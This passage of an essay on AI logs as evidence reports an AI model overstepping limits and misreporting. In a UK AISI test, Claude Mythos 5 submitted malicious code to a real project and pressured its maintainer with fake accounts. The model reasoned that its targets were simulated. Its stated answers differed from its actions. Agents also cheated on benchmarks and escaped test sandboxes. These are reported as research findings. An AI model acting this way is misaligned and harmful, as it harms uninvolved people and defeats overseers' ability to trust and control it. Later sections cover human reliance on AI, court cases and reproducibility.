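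AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found that in 10 of them an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

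A basic record of that run would be almost useless. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the run ended when the model used up its token budget while it was still pressing the maintainers. The record would contain the instructions for a legitimate exercise but no solution.

The full log also showed that the model first tried permitted methods and failed, and that the testers' instructions had mistakenly put the intended route off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had such faulty instructions in 10 runs and tried the forbidden route in seven.

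The log also contained the model's statement that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that shortening the context could preserve this view. When they condensed the trajectory with the same process the test had used, the summary called real people "personas". It also stated that the maintainer was an AI agent, on the basis that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. A model that continued from the summary would be given that guess as an established fact, like the 0.12 in the supplier's case.

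With the trajectory, the investigators could also check the model's reasons against what it had done. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, one of its arguments for "simulated" was that the project matched the theme of the exercise. The trajectory showed that the model had found the project by searching for that theme, so the match was not evidence. Someone who had only the model's answer might have found this argument convincing. The model also occasionally cited its own earlier post to the project as evidence.

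Refusals in the log could easily mislead a reader. Where the investigators had only summaries of the model's reasoning, 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. The original run also contained a refusal, which Järviniemi and colleagues think came from the separate model that writes the summaries. A reader who took it for the agent's own reasoning would conclude that the agent recognised it was doing wrong and carried on anyway.

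### Replays with altered facts

The log showed that Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated, but not whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues took the trajectory up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, condensed it, and removed the wording that described real people as simulated. They then inserted up to 16 clarifications, such as that the accounts were long-standing or that the attack would affect real people. The model continued from each version for up to 50 turns. Another model, with no internet access, supplied the tool results, so the replays could not affect anyone.

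Anthropic ran its own replays, also with simulated tool results, and Bot Mutiny gives the figures. The table combines the two sets.

| Replays by | Starting point | Change to what the model read | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early in the run | None | 83% |
| Anthropic | Early in the run | The model's earlier reasoning notes possible harm to real people | 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | None | 98% |
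| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | The transcript shows that the developers are real | 95% |
| AISI | Just before the malicious code | 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| AISI | Just before the malicious code | The same, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | 3 of 25 |

AISI's samples are small, but the exact 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval is 86% to 100% for 25 out of 25, and about 3% to 31% for 3 out of 25. AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

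These results count against the simplest explanation, that the model attacked because a misleading summary described the maintainer as simulated. AISI had removed that wording from every version, and the attack continued anyway. The wording may still have mattered earlier, when the model was choosing a target.

An early change worked, but a later one had little effect, and Anthropic suggests this is because the model had built up a kind of "momentum". The early change put a thought about harm into the model's own reasoning, while the later one supplied a fact about the developers. Either the timing or the kind of change might explain the difference in effect. A thought about harm also hints at what the model should do next.

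Momentum doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in AISI's last row an explicit prohibition stopped 22 of 25 runs at a late stage. One of the 16 clarifications had already stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target. At that stage, telling the model not to attack had a far larger effect than telling it facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. The prohibition's three failures are still worrying, although AISI points out that such a limit would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's instructions, not in a summary.

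The investigators also questioned the model directly from the same starting points. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. When it resumed the task from the same summaries, it attacked. Several other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. Questioning an agent about its log is therefore a poor way to learn what it would do, even when its answers are correct.

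### What the investigations could not explain

The central question is whether the belief that the targets were simulated caused the attack or was only used to justify it. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that AISI cautions the evidence doesn't settle this.

Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards justification as the explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

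Another possible explanation is that the model had learned to expect a simulation, since most exercises of this type really are simulated. Such a model might make one-sided errors without being motivated to finish the task. But a fixed expectation would not explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the attack went on. The investigators had Claude Opus 5 judge the tool results from 25 runs of that experiment. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for one in one run, and neither in six. Motivated reasoning therefore seems the better explanation, but AISI lacks the information about the model's training needed to confirm it.

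It is also unclear why newer models behave better. In a separate AISI evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI replies that the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The logs can't show which explanation is right, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

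METR is receiving the transcripts for an independent review.

### Searching large numbers of logs

After an incident like this, an organisation will want to know whether it has missed others. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts containing close to four million messages. That is too many for people to read closely, so models do most of the scanning.

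Automated reading of logs finds behavior that can't be seen from scores. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, then used a model to help inspect the logs. Some agents had searched the web for the benchmark itself instead of solving the task, and some had used the wrong credit card when booking flights. An agent that finds the answers online may get full marks, even though the log shows it never used the skill being tested. AISI separately analyzed runs of its own cyber tests and found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes.

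Knowing what a search has missed is harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting files for METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had left out. They were left out because Anthropic's list of runs that could go online was incomplete, not because the model had hidden anything.

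The company then ran a much broader search, covering 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again, and found no others as severe.

This is reassuring, but four successes are a weak test of a search. If the search catches a share *r* of such incidents, the chance that it catches all four is *r*⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives

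*r* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47,

so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half. It isn't an independent test either, as Anthropic knew about the four when it designed the search, and all of them came from tests built by the same partner. A better check would be to plant realistic incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

Some of the planted cases should include plausible excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. Opus 5 judged the evidence in AISI's 25 runs from the tool calls and results, without seeing the model's reasoning. An auditor can likewise have one reader judge only the actions and another judge the whole log, then look closely at the runs on which they disagree.

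## Tracing what the person did with the output

Even the most complete log ends when the assistant or agent delivers its answer. To explain the firm's decision, the lawyer also needs to know what the analyst did with that answer before writing "high risk" in a memo.

### Four histories behind one file

Four different sequences of events could leave the same prompt and output. The analyst may have copied the verdict without looking at the accounts again, or may have gone back to them, checked the cash balance and the filing date, and agreed. The analyst may have already decided to turn the supplier down and only wanted a tidy paragraph for the memo. Or the output may have influenced the analyst, who read "thin cash reserves", looked at the accounts with that phrase in mind, found the reserves thin, and now sincerely remembers judging the matter independently.

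| What the analyst did | Evidence that points to it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the answer | The memo repeats the output's wording, and the analyst saved it two minutes after the output arrived | The analyst may have studied the accounts the day before |
| Checked it and agreed | The analyst opened the accounts after reading the output, redid a calculation or corrected a mistake in the output | An open file is not always a read file |
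| Had already decided | A note or email from before the first prompt gives the same verdict | The note may follow an earlier chat that nobody logged |
| Was steered without noticing | An earlier note gives a different verdict, and only the output came in between | The analyst may have changed their mind on a second look |

A judgment saved before the first prompt is the most useful of these. If the analyst had already written "high risk", the logged chat can't have supplied that verdict, and if they had written "low risk", something changed their mind. Rejected outputs also help, because an analyst who rejected an answer for relying on last year's accounts was evidently checking answers against the accounts, at least that time.

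In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.*, a federal judge in New York, Brown (2025), took into account when an expert witness had used ChatGPT. Joseph Ferlito sued over a splitting maul, a kind of axe, whose head had come off and hit him in the face. His expert, Mark Lehnert, wrote a report recommending a metal pin to hold the head on. Lehnert then asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to a handle, and was "quite amazed" that its answer matched his. Brown let Lehnert testify, finding little risk that ChatGPT had impaired his judgment, because he used it after writing the report and had decades of relevant experience.

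Harbor Freight accepted that the report came before the ChatGPT query. This was fortunate for Lehnert, because the evidence Brown cited for the sequence was Lehnert's own testimony, and Brown also criticised him for overstating things on the stand. If the sequence had been disputed, the report's version history and the time of the query would have been much better evidence.

### What happens when researchers record the first judgment

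Experiments can distinguish some of these histories by collecting people's judgments before showing them the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an assistant called CORA. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

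The study's counts imply that in 577 of the 736 decisions, the physician's final answer matched a correct answer from CORA. In 467 of those, the physician had given the same answer before seeing CORA's, and in the other 110 the physician switched to it. Someone who had only CORA's output and the final answer could not tell the two groups apart.

Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had started out right and CORA was wrong. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported CORA, but in only 2 of the other 25. So evidence that someone opened the sources doesn't prove that checking them protected that person from error. The sources may have persuaded these physicians, or the physicians may have read the sources generously because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. The study can't show which happened, because the physicians themselves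 rated whether the sources supported CORA.

In the other six of the 23 harmful changes, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given. So even a record of judgments before and after seeing the AI's output doesn't prove that the AI caused a change. Some of the improvement may also have come from taking a second look, since no group did so without CORA.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of cause. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six invented cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice available to one group, which did significantly worse than the other. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

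People may not notice how much an AI summary influences them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 278 people judged four products to buy for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, and a third time after seeing the other. Whichever source came first anchored their opinion, and only the reviews could shift that opinion when seen second. Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had moved their ratings more.

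Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". The term may be too strong, because people can find a summary unhelpful and still know that it swayed them. Recognising the influence may not be enough to resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder et al., 2026), participants acknowledged the influence of AI arguments tailored to their situation but still gave up judgments they had already reasoned through, even though they did not rate the AI as significantly more correct or trustworthy.

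AI advice can also stop a person from answering "I don't know" without the log showing it. In the fourth study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 853 people answered questions with or without unrequested AI advice. When they had no financial incentive, they answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. The analyst had two pages of accounts, and perhaps the best answer was that they weren't enough. If the assistant's verdict stopped the analyst from reaching that view, neither the prompt nor the output would show it.

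### Why copied text doesn't measure reliance

CBS News reported that the plaintiffs in the 3M case claimed Autenrieth had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his expert report. Irish Legal News' *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* gives a range of 85% to 90% and reports that Autenrieth admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had created most of the report. Either figure measures only how much of the text came from ChatGPT, not how much of the opinion did.

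An expert could dictate 80 rough sentences of analysis, ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, and use the corrected sentences in a 100-sentence report. The report's overlap with the chatbot's output would be 80%, but the opinion would be entirely the expert's. Another expert could ask a chatbot who was at fault, believe the answer, and write all 100 sentences personally. The overlap could then be close to zero even though the opinion came from the chatbot.

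A better method is to find where each important claim in the report first appears, whether in earlier notes, a prompt or an output. Autenrieth's main conclusion, that 3M was 0% at fault, appeared in his prompt before it appeared in ChatGPT's draft. ChatGPT therefore didn't originate it, which is almost the opposite of what the 80% figure suggests. An opponent should instead trace the technical reasons for the conclusion.

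According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), Autenrieth uploaded images of gas detection equipment and asked ChatGPT, "what am I looking at?" The question suggests that he lacked basic knowledge he needed for the report, but he could also have been testing the chatbot or trying to identify a particular part. The lawyer would want to know what he asked next and whether the reply ended up in the report.

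The Shell case is an example of influence without copied text, because the model's part was to help choose which documents Oreskes read.

Low overlap can mislead researchers too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without it, and the researchers called this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against widespread copying, but a doctor could accept a suggested diagnosis and still write the note in their usual style. The trial also found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans, which is more relevant to whether doctors relied on the chatbot. However, the averages could stay the same if the chatbot led some doctors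 to order a test and others not to.

### People don't log their reasoning either

Credit analysts weren't expected to log their thoughts before chatbots existed, so it may seem unfair to demand it now. People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Similarly, the language model's explanation cited a cartoon's popularity when the cartoon's place in a list had mattered more.

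The objection is a strong one, but the stockings are an extreme case because they did not differ in quality. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people report their reasons accurately when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause. An analyst who says that a late filing mattered may well be right, but is less likely to notice the effect of having read the assistant's answer before the accounts.

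Defenders of human experts reply that lawyers can cross-examine a person, who has to answer for the opinion. A lawyer can ask the analyst whether an on-time filing would have changed the verdict, then point to another supplier that filed late and won a contract. A chatbot can answer hypothetical questions too, and an expert can test it hundreds of times from a fresh start, which nobody can do to a witness. Cross-examination is therefore not clearly better at finding causes, but it has the advantage that the witness has something to lose. According to Plagiarism Today, whose author also works as an expert witness, an episode like Autenrieth's often ends an expert's career.

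The reply is weaker when the expert can't explain what the model contributed. In *Matter of Weber*, more questions about Copilot would not have helped, because the expert didn't have the answers.

How much this matters depends on whether the expert can support the opinion without the model's output. Lehnert could defend the metal pin from his own experience and point to mauls on the market that had one, so removing the ChatGPT exchange would not have weakened his argument. Oreskes could defend every document she cited but could not explain why the filter had left others out. If the disputed figure comes from the model and the expert can't recalculate it, the expert is vouching for a number that lawyers can't test through cross-examination.

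Experts rely on instruments they can't fully explain. A doctor can testify about a scan without understanding the physics of the scanner, but other witnesses can explain how the scanner works, and studies have measured how often it is wrong. An expert who uses a chatbot for an essential step needs comparable evidence for that kind of task. Without it, an expert who is willing to answer for the opinion gives the court someone to blame but no way to check the step. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) write in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* that the penalty for undetected AI errors in an expert's report can range from a mild rebuke to exclusion of the expert's opinions.

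Long experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures don't describe any real product, but they are still likely to be used to challenge a witness who testifies "I would have noticed a mistake."

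### A form to complete at the time

A professional can preserve much of the missing evidence in a few minutes by filling in a short form. The example below uses the agent that misread $12 million in cash as $1.2 million, but assumes this time that the analyst opened the accounts before accepting the agent's answer.

| Entry | Example | What an adversary can check | What rests on the person's word |
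|---|---|---|---|
| My view before using the AI | "Moderate risk. Cash looks adequate. I haven't checked the filings." | When the analyst saved it, if an outside party holds a hash | That it was sincere and followed no unlogged chat |
| What I asked, and where the full log is | "Rate the credit risk", with the run's identifier | The request, against the provider's or firm's log | That there were no other requests on a private account |
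| What I opened before accepting the answer | Page 2 of the accounts and the filing register | File and browser history | That the analyst read them |
| What I checked | "Cash 12, debts 10, so the ratio is 1.2 and not 0.12." | The calculation, against the accounts | When the analyst did it, unless the software recorded the time |
| What I rejected or changed | "Removed 'thin cash reserves'." | The output and the memo's edit history | Why the analyst made the change |
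| My final view and reasons | "Moderate risk, because of the late filing." | Whether the view changed and whether the accounts support it | That these reasons produced the view |
| What I could not verify or explain | "Why the filing was late." | Whether the evidence was available at the time | That the list is complete |

The analyst has to record a view in the first entry before seeing any AI output. If the firm's software displays a verdict as soon as someone opens the supplier's file, the firm should delay the verdict until the analyst has saved that entry.

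People may also fill in the form by rote, particularly if disagreeing with the AI means more work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people extracted emissions data from company reports. Participants were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra effort. The form should therefore require as much writing to accept an answer as to reject one.

A firm can test whether its analysts check the assistant's answers by occasionally giving them answers with known errors, then withdrawing those answers before anyone acts on them. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) used a similar design with students, who reviewed eight AI writing suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. An analyst who accepts 95% of the assistant's answers may be careless or may have a very good assistant. The share of planted errors the analyst catches helps distinguish the two, and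 the firm can show an adversary the results without relying on anyone's memory.

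## Checking the conclusion without relying on the record

The supplier's lawyer could also ignore the analyst's file and test whether the supplier was a bad risk. Machine-learning researchers have checked one another's results for years, with and without the original materials, and much of what they learned applies to prompt logs.

*Repeating* a study means running it again with the same materials and set-up. *Reproducing* it means running the original materials somewhere else, and *replicating* it means testing the same claim with new materials. If the firm sends its old prompt again, it repeats the exchange. If the supplier's expert runs the firm's prompt and documents on another system, the expert is trying to reproduce it. A credit analyst who never sees the chat and rates the supplier from its accounts is trying to replicate the conclusion. Other authors use these words differently,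 so a reader told that a result "replicated" should check which parts were new.

### What researchers learned from their own experiments

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a program to control a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard test would have indicated two different methods (*p* = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this one split doesn't show how often such a difference occurs. Still, if two sides in a dispute each ran a prompt five times, random variation between runs could lead them to disagree.

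The name of a method was a poor guide to what had run. Three public implementations of the same algorithm, using networks of the same size, scored about 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to write working code for 255 papers from their descriptions, without looking at any code their authors had released. A paper passed if the new code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, and 162 (63.5%) passed. The other 93 may still be correct, since a paper can leave out a detail that the method needs.

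*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that attempts to reproduce papers succeeded 85% of the time when the papers' authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. Papers with released code were not reproduced significantly more often than those without. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to answer questions, so the help itself probably accounts for only part of the difference. Even so, a lawyer may learn more by questioning the analyst soon after the decision than by reading a longer file.

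Pineau and colleagues also report that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked researchers in 2019 to share the code for their accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to about 74%. But during the review, reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code and only 2,255 times that they had looked at it.

Some researchers objected to the policy, arguing that shared code lets others copy its mistakes. Pineau and colleagues agree that this is a good reason to write new code from the description, but reply that having the original code makes both checking and rewriting much easier.

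*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) shows how serious such mistakes can be. *Leakage* occurs when a model's test score benefits from information the model wouldn't have in real use. One study, for example, predicted which patients had high blood pressure using data that included whether they took drugs for it. The paper collects reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers.

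Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper in their review that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, had this problem. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better. Re-running the original code on the original data would have produced the same inflated scores, because the mistake was part of the procedure. Finding the errors required inspecting the code and data, because nobody could have found them by reading the papers alone.

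The same thing can happen with a prompt log. Suppose the folder the firm gave its assistant included an old memo that wrongly called the supplier a bad risk, and the assistant adopted the memo's view. Every re-run would reach the recorded conclusion. A credit analyst who worked only from the accounts would not be misled by the memo.

### Studies that used commercial language models

Research that relies on hosted models has additional problems. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Thirty-five came with no code or data, and another 15 with too little to use. The researchers then tried to reproduce the papers that used OpenAI's models.

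| Papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Used OpenAI's models and shared materials that looked complete | 18 |
| Had materials that the researchers could run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Fifty of the 85 papers reported their prompts, so prompts were not the main thing missing. Most failures had ordinary causes, such as absent scripts, unlisted software versions and bugs. The only common obstacle specific to commercial models was that the provider had withdrawn them.

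The largest discrepancy was in a study of how well GPT-4 translates programs into other programming languages. The study reported success for 79.9% of programs written in Python, but the rate never exceeded 56% in 15 new runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The original paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and nobody can tell how much of the gap came from that choice.

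"None fully reproduced" sounds worse than it is. The researchers counted a figure as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. One of the five studies had 32 figures to check. Even if nothing had changed, the chance that all 32 would fall inside their ranges, assuming independence, is

0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. In fact 25 did, and the others missed by small amounts. Angermeir and colleagues also chose not to contact the original authors, to keep their own work independent. Given Raff's results, some of the 13 papers that looked complete but didn't run might have worked with a little help.

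Official approval of the materials didn't reliably show that they would remain usable. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, awards a badge for materials that reviewers consider complete and reusable. About a year after the conferences, half of the papers with this badge no longer met its requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also concludes that badges don't consistently guarantee that code will run.

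A lawyer who receives an agent's log or a set of scripts should have someone try them on a clean computer within days, while the person who made any missing file may still have a copy and remember what it did.

### How much of the checking AI agents can do

Agents are reducing the effort this work takes, particularly when the original code exists. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, agents must get a paper's released code to run and recover its results. Its maintainers declared the benchmark solved after they corrected some grading errors and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with new agent software. The benchmark includes only papers whose code was known to work, so most people challenging a conclusion face a harder task.

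*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 100 recent machine-learning papers, with whatever materials the authors had released, and asked them to reproduce one main result from each. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks from other fields, including antenna design, chemistry and robotics.

| What the agent received | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Working code and data | *CORE-Bench Hard* | Solved |
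| Code, data and trained weights | Salunkhe and colleagues | 41% of papers |
| Code and data, but no weights | Salunkhe and colleagues | 27% of papers |
| Data, but no code | Salunkhe and colleagues | 15% of papers |
| The paper, a task description and scientific software | Wu and colleagues | 14% of tasks |

The rows involve different papers and different standards of success, so the missing materials don't explain all of the decline. Salunkhe and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models, which would probably have done better. The best agent in the last row was GPT-6 Astra, and newer models have appeared since. In 63 of the 400 runs in *RECLAIM*, the agent's main error was writing its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

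Wu and colleagues used a strict procedure that would also suit a disputed agent run. They deleted everything the agent had produced except its submitted package, then reran that package in a fresh copy of the software environment without network access. Only results from the new run counted. This exposed submissions that relied on stored results and could not generate them again. It also distinguished them, as the final figures alone could not, from submissions that ran properly but reached a wrong conclusion, for instance because the agent had modelled the wrong physical set-up.

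Correct formatting isn't a reliable sign of sound work either. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, the experimenter removed or garbled some of the evidence given to a model. The model then produced correctly formatted output slightly more often, but its success at the task fell in all nine comparisons. The experiment covered one model and 60 cases.

Agents can also disagree with one another. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers from another large conference. They examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, about 12%. In 242 cases, independent teams got conflicting results on the same paper. An agent's failure to reproduce a conclusion is therefore a reason for a person to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong.

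### Conclusions that need no log

Some conclusions are easy to check without knowing where they came from. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the steps, or on how many attempts failed first.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. A mathematician can run the checker on either proof without seeing the prompts. Axiom Math's work also exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. Mathematicians had been able to read those arguments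 for years, so a full written account of the reasoning did not guarantee that every step was right.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should and that the proof assumes no unwanted axioms. The first check is easy for Fermat's theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. It is harder for the classification, because its statement depends on definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proof could be valid but establish a different theorem.

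People can check many claims in ordinary work without a record of how the AI reached them. Anyone with the supplier's accounts can divide $12 million in cash by $10 million in short-term debts and get 1.2. If an agent reported 0.12, that figure is wrong even if the log is perfect. A lawyer can read a cited case to see whether it supports the point, but this confirms only the citation. A brief can cite ten real cases accurately and still leave out the one that overruled them.

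### Where the path still matters

A log can remain important because of omissions and because some questions have no answer that an outsider can look up.

A forecast is hard to check even after the event. Suppose the analyst's assistant had put the chance that the supplier would default within a year at 30%, and a rival analyst had put it at 5%. If the supplier survives, the rival's forecast looks better, but only slightly, because the two forecasts gave survival a probability of 95% and 70%:

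0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4

Survival was only 1.4 times as likely on the rival's view. A firm with hundreds of forecasts can run a much stronger test by checking whether about 30% of the suppliers it gave a 30% chance of default did default. That test works only if the firm kept every forecast, including those that look bad in hindsight.

The arithmetic in a valuation is easy to check, but the assumptions are not. A business that earns $1 million a year indefinitely is worth $12.5 million at a discount rate of 8% ($1 million / 0.08) and $10 million at 10%, and both calculations are correct. An opponent can attack the choice of 8% without seeing any prompts, much as Judge Schopf rejected Ranson's starting date in *Matter of Weber*. The prompts would also show whether the expert had tried other rates first.

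Judgments of fault depend even more on the question. Two engineers could agree about every service record in the 3M case and still divide the blame differently. The best independent check is to give the same records to several other engineers with a neutral question, without telling them who is paying or what the first expert concluded. If they all assign 3M a substantial share of the blame, "0% at fault" is hard to defend. If they differ widely, the records aren't enough to decide fault, and how the first expert framed the question matters more.

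### Sampling the documents an AI rejected

Document screening, which Oreskes's team used in the Connecticut case, combines both difficulties. The documents that matter may be among those nobody read. But an outsider can learn a good deal without seeing any prompts by reading a random sample of the documents the AI rejected.

The earlier example, with invented numbers, had 100,000 documents. The filter returned 2,000 and rejected 98,000. Suppose Shell's reviewers read 300 of the rejected documents, chosen at random, and find none that is relevant. The formula used earlier for re-runs that never match the record gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on *p*, the share of the rejected documents that are relevant:

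*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the filter probably missed no more than about 1% of what it rejected. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

One per cent sounds negligible, but 0.99% of 98,000 is about 970 documents. The filter had found 1,500 relevant ones, so it may have caught as few as

1,500 / (1,500 + 970) ≈ 0.61,

or 61% of the total. In the example it had in fact missed 500, a quarter of all the relevant documents. That is about 0.5% of the rejects, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 22% of the time. A sample of 3,000 with no relevant documents would be far more convincing. It would lower the bound to about 0.1%, or 98 documents, and the filter would then have caught at least 94%.

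These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every relevant document they read. If they spot only 80%, the bound for 300 documents rises from 0.99% to about 1.24%. As with re-runs, the two sides should agree in advance on what counts, and someone other than the expert should draw the sample. Mixing in some documents that the filter accepted also helps, because the reviewers then don't know which ones they are expected to find irrelevant.

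The test doesn't require the prompts, model name or temperature, and it works even if the provider has withdrawn the model. It does require a list of the documents the filter rejected. Shell could compile that list by removing the documents Oreskes read from the set it handed over, provided she can still identify the ones she read.

A low rate of missed documents doesn't rule out one disastrous omission. If a single memo among the 98,000 would decide the case, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. Shell would do better to search its own files for such a memo.

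The rate also doesn't show whether the omissions favour one side. To find out, the reviewers need a sample large enough to contain some missed documents. With 500 relevant documents among the rejects, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15. Suppose 13 of those 15 help Shell, but only a fifth of the relevant documents that the filter accepted do. Chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and Shell could tell the court that the filter had left Oreskes with a slanted selection. But Shell would still need to see the team's instructions to find out whether their wording caused the slant or the model missed the helpful documents because they used vaguer language.
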